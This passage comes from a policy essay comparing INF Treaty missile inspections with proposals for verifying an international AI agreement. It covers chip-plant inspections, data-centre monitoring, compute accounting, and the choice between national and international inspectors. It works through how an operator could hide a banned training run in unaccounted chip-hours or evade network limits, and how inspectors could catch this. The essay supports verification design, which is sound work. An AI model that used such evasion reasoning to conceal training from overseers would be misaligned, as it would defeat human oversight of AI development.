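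However, those inspectors had come to see American missiles. TSMC is a Taiwanese company, so its plants are more like the Pershing IA missiles that West Germany owned. Richter writes that Washington insisted on a treaty between the two superpowers only. Chancellor Helmut Kohl therefore promised separately to destroy the West German missiles, and INF inspections did not verify their destruction. An AI agreement that treated TSMC the same way would leave the most important AI chip factories out of its inspections.

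Scher and colleagues use Taiwan's nuclear safeguards as a model instead. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It allows IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could let Taiwan accept chip inspections without China having to recognise it as a state.

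The IAEA's arrangement deals with Taiwan's legal status, but its inspectors work for an international agency, while the MIRI draft relies heavily on the United States and China each being able to check for itself. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan would have strong reasons to refuse inspectors sent by Beijing. If only international inspectors could enter, China would have to trust their reports about the plants that matter most. The threat of a production halt under Article VI would give Taiwan a strong incentive to accept some form of inspection, but it would not make Taiwan more willing to admit Chinese inspectors.

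### Commercial secrets

The Soviet Union protected the SS-25's design secrets by letting American inspectors X-ray only two narrow strips of the missile. A chipmaker would find it harder to reveal so little, because inspectors need to know what share of its processors work in order to check its production records, and that share is among a chipmaker's most sensitive figures.

The INF rules on confidentiality would give a chipmaker limited protection. The Inspection Protocol, as published by FAS, barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without permission from their own side. That stopped them from talking to the press, but they could tell their own government everything. This would be a serious concern at TSMC if the inspectors came from a country trying to build a rival chip industry.

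Baker argues that governments have managed similar worries in nuclear inspections by escorting the inspectors and checking their equipment. Instruments at a chip plant might also count wafers without revealing how the plant made them. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better chip manufacturing, so a member could not lawfully use much of what its inspectors learned unless it left the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten consider production monitoring technically feasible but do not assess these commercial problems or sovereignty. They warn that such obstacles might stop an agreement before the technical ones do, and in Taiwan's case that seems likely.

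## Could the same approach show how AI chips are being used?

The same approach could show only a little about how AI chips are being used. The Americans at Votkinsk identified objects as they left a plant, but inspectors at a data centre would have to learn what its chips are calculating. The same chips in the same racks can run a permitted chatbot one day and train a prohibited model the next. The finished model is a file of numbers that could leave over a cable or on a drive in somebody's pocket.

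Article VII of the MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would require every declared data centre to accept continuous on-site verification. Possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and security devices on the chips themselves. Operators would also declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to check the declaration.

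### Telling training from ordinary use

The main task is to tell training apart from inference (running a finished model to answer users). In a large training run, many chips each process part of the data and repeatedly pool their adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In inference, a small group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model and work alone, sending out little more than text.

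Scher and colleagues treat measurements of a data centre's power, heat and network traffic as a version of perimeter monitoring, and say they can give only "some clues". A power meter would show if a supposedly idle hall was running at full load. It would be less useful for identifying the work, since both training and inference can keep chips busy. Scher and Thiergart think sorting workloads by power use would probably be difficult if a government were trying to deceive inspectors. It might be easier if inspectors could see the code for a while and learn the power pattern of each kind of work.

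Section IX(13)(a) of the Inspection Protocol to the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) let inspectors look inside any vehicle that was big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile but that the host had declared to hold none. In drawing this comparison, Scher and colleagues write that inspectors could weigh and scan departing vehicles and correctly add that they could not enter the plant, but mistakenly say that they could not go inside the trucks either. Correcting this slightly weakens the analogy, because the equivalent of looking inside a vehicle would be to read the traffic on a data centre's cables, which is usually encrypted and full of users' private messages.

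A more promising idea is to limit the network so that the chips cannot efficiently train a model together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. If the slow connection carried one megabyte a second, it could send about a million characters of text each second, enough for thousands of users at once. But one full set of adjustments to a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send. A training run normally needs many thousands of these exchanges.

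Inspectors would still have to check, in person or by camera, that nobody added a faster cable. If 16 H100s need two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, 128 could reach it in three months without any outside connection, so the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would need another check. Developers may also learn to compress the adjustments or share them less often. Scher and Thiergart list progress in this kind of distributed training among the main difficulties for verification.

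### Accounting for the chips' time

Another method is to account for computing time. The operator records what each chip did, inspectors confirm a sample of the records, and the two sides check whether enough unexplained time remains for a banned training run.

The accounts would have to be almost complete. Sixteen H100s running for two years provide about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so it could complete a banned run of 280,000 chip-hours using 3.9% of that month's total. If it spread the run over a year, it would need 0.3% of the year's total.

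Inspectors could catch false records by rerunning declared work. Suppose they divide a month's work into equal slices, and a falsely described slice always fails the test. The arithmetic is then the same as for dummy chips in a shipment, so about 75 random reruns would give a 95% chance of catching a run hidden in 3.9% of the month's work. Spreading the run over a year would barely help the cheat, because about 78 reruns a month would give inspectors the same chance of catching it over the year. At a site ten times as large, catching the same run would take about ten times as many reruns.

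These numbers look manageable, but each rerun might require the model, its code and its training data, which companies and armed forces want to keep secret. A rerun also requires computers that both sides trust. Reruns can test only work that the operator has declared, so inspectors would need the power meters or some device on the chips to catch chips that are working while the records show them as idle.

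### What is not ready

Scher and Thiergart describe one such device, a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips that chip communicates with. An enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security mechanisms for chips and thought good ones would take another two to five years.

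Most of the other methods also need years of research. Until those methods are ready, Scher and Thiergart would often rely on physical access instead. As a blunter fallback, Article VII requires chips to be switched off if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about their use. This part of the article is most like Votkinsk, because inspectors can confirm that a chip is off without knowing anything about the work it does. Switching chips off would be expensive, and governments would have good reason to argue about how much assurance is enough.

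Inference can also be dangerous, for example if an existing model does the research needed to build a more powerful one. Scher and colleagues admit that this is much harder to detect than the training of a new model. They found some reassurance in the fact that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of such research, but that reassurance has not lasted. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Slow network connections would not solve this problem, because they are designed to let inference continue.

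### Checking secret work without reading it

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They base this on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to split training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that the rules may have to cover secret military work.

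Under one proposed scheme, data centres would install hardware built only for verification, and the two sides would set up a separate data centre that both had checked. That centre could test sensitive information without revealing it to either government. As Lawfare explains the principle, one side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can confirm that the right program and data were used.

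The INF negotiators had a similar aim but simpler tools. CargoScan could image only two strips of a missile. In most other INF inspections, inspectors had to ask the host's escorts to take photographs, and each side kept a copy of every print. Inspectors' equipment stayed at the airport where they entered the country, in a store that neither side could open alone. A jointly checked data centre would apply the same idea to computers. A yes or no answer about a training run might reveal even less than an X-ray of a rocket stage.

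Both sides of the INF Treaty could understand a camera or a tape measure, but an AI chip has billions of tiny components, and a hidden flaw might leak secrets or let a false record pass. Harack and colleagues reject the common view that digital verification is harder than physical verification, and point to the cryptography that already protects the internet. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a record since a device signed it, but the two sides must still trust the device. When the Americans could not use CargoScan, they could still count a missile's stages by flashlight, whereas nobody can open a chip and see what it has been calculating.

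Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better technology will make verification steadily easier. Better analysis of a data centre's records would help inspectors catch cheating, but also work out secrets they were not supposed to learn. If the agreement restricts the records to prevent this, more doubt remains, which opponents at home can use to demand more access. Harack and colleagues' scheme might weaken this cycle, since inspectors who receive only a yes or no have little to analyse, but it would not settle how much doubt a government should accept.

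Daley's historical example is the 1963 negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. An AI agreement could similarly leave out military data centres. Article VII already makes some allowance for them by letting sensitive sites replace some visits by foreign inspectors with automated checks, but those checks are the part that is least ready.

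### Whose inspectors?

The inspectors at Votkinsk worked for the United States, and an AI agreement could likewise have countries send their own inspectors, or it could create an international inspectorate. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, opens with Votkinsk but argues for an international inspectorate. The paper came out of a two-day online research sprint in April 2026 and uses a database at Uppsala University in Sweden that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties.

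The parties' own inspectors carried out 95% of the verification mechanisms in treaties between two countries, while international bodies carried out 47% of those in treaties among several countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate, modelled partly on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The inspectorate would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors to investigate anything unusual. Some computing anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have tended not to demand one when the suspect has a powerful ally.

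Countries inspected each other in the other 53% of the multilateral mechanisms, so the data do not quite show that such a treaty requires an inspectorate. The practical argument for one is better, because hundreds of separate inspections between pairs of countries would be hard to organise, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same database and reports that international bodies carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications, although they ran only 21% of all the mechanisms. Thirteen cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that neutrality is useful when one country suspects another.

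However, the treaties with the strongest checks were mostly between two rivals. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how much inspectors could see and whether a government could refuse them. The INF Treaty came third with 54, behind START I and its successor, New START. Treaties among many countries had weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons. The exact scores depend on how much weight each feature gets, but Wan and colleagues also expect deep access to be much harder to obtain for AI.

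A mix of national and international inspectors seems most realistic. The United States and China would probably each want their own people to check the other's largest data centres, as the MIRI draft allows, while an international body could handle the many smaller countries.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three reasons why AI would be harder to inspect than weapons. One is that AI is dual-use. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. Inspectors might have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by limiting the size of training runs, whatever their purpose.

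Staffing is another difficulty. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would need some people with those engineers' skills to examine code and reruns, but far fewer of them to count chips and check cables. Most of the Americans at Votkinsk were contractors, and not all of them were missile specialists.

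The speed of change is probably the most serious of the three. The chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, and the Americans could look for the same 20-centimetre difference for 13 years because the SS-20 did not change. AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, so a delay like CargoScan's, of almost two years, could make an AI monitoring device obsolete before anyone used it.

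### Would rivals let the inspectors in?

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) draw on their experience in nuclear weapons policy to argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, though technology also limited it. They criticise AI writers for too readily mixing two kinds of nuclear inspection. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while arms control inspectors check whether rival states are complying with a weapons agreement. Scher and colleagues mix the two, citing the INF Treaty alongside the IAEA's 1,400 cameras. This is partly justified, since a data centre may do civilian and military work on the same chips.

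Panda and McKeon also call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". The INF negotiators had to specify which rocket stages counted as lookalikes. An AI treaty would have to specify, for example, whether training a model, stopping for six months and then continuing counts as one training run or two. The MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic governance might help a later agreement, because a government that can't get reliable records from its own companies would have little evidence to give foreign inspectors.

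The INF precedent still shows that rivals can accept resident inspectors at some of their most sensitive sites, even if inspectors at a data centre would need completely different techniques. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, let Americans live beside a working weapons plant for 13 years and X-ray the missiles that came out. *If you can't trust then verify* goes further, claiming that verification kept the treaty going "in the absence of trust".

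That last claim is too strong, because US–Soviet relations had been warming since 1985, before the two sides signed the treaty. The American inspectors stayed outside the factory, while Article VII would put foreign inspectors inside many data centres. A deeper difference, according to Daley, is that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that it was vulnerable to the other, while a government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance may see no reason to accept limits. He therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which each country declares large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, but remains free to carry them out. The leading country would then have less to give up, though inspectors would still need a way to detect undeclared runs.
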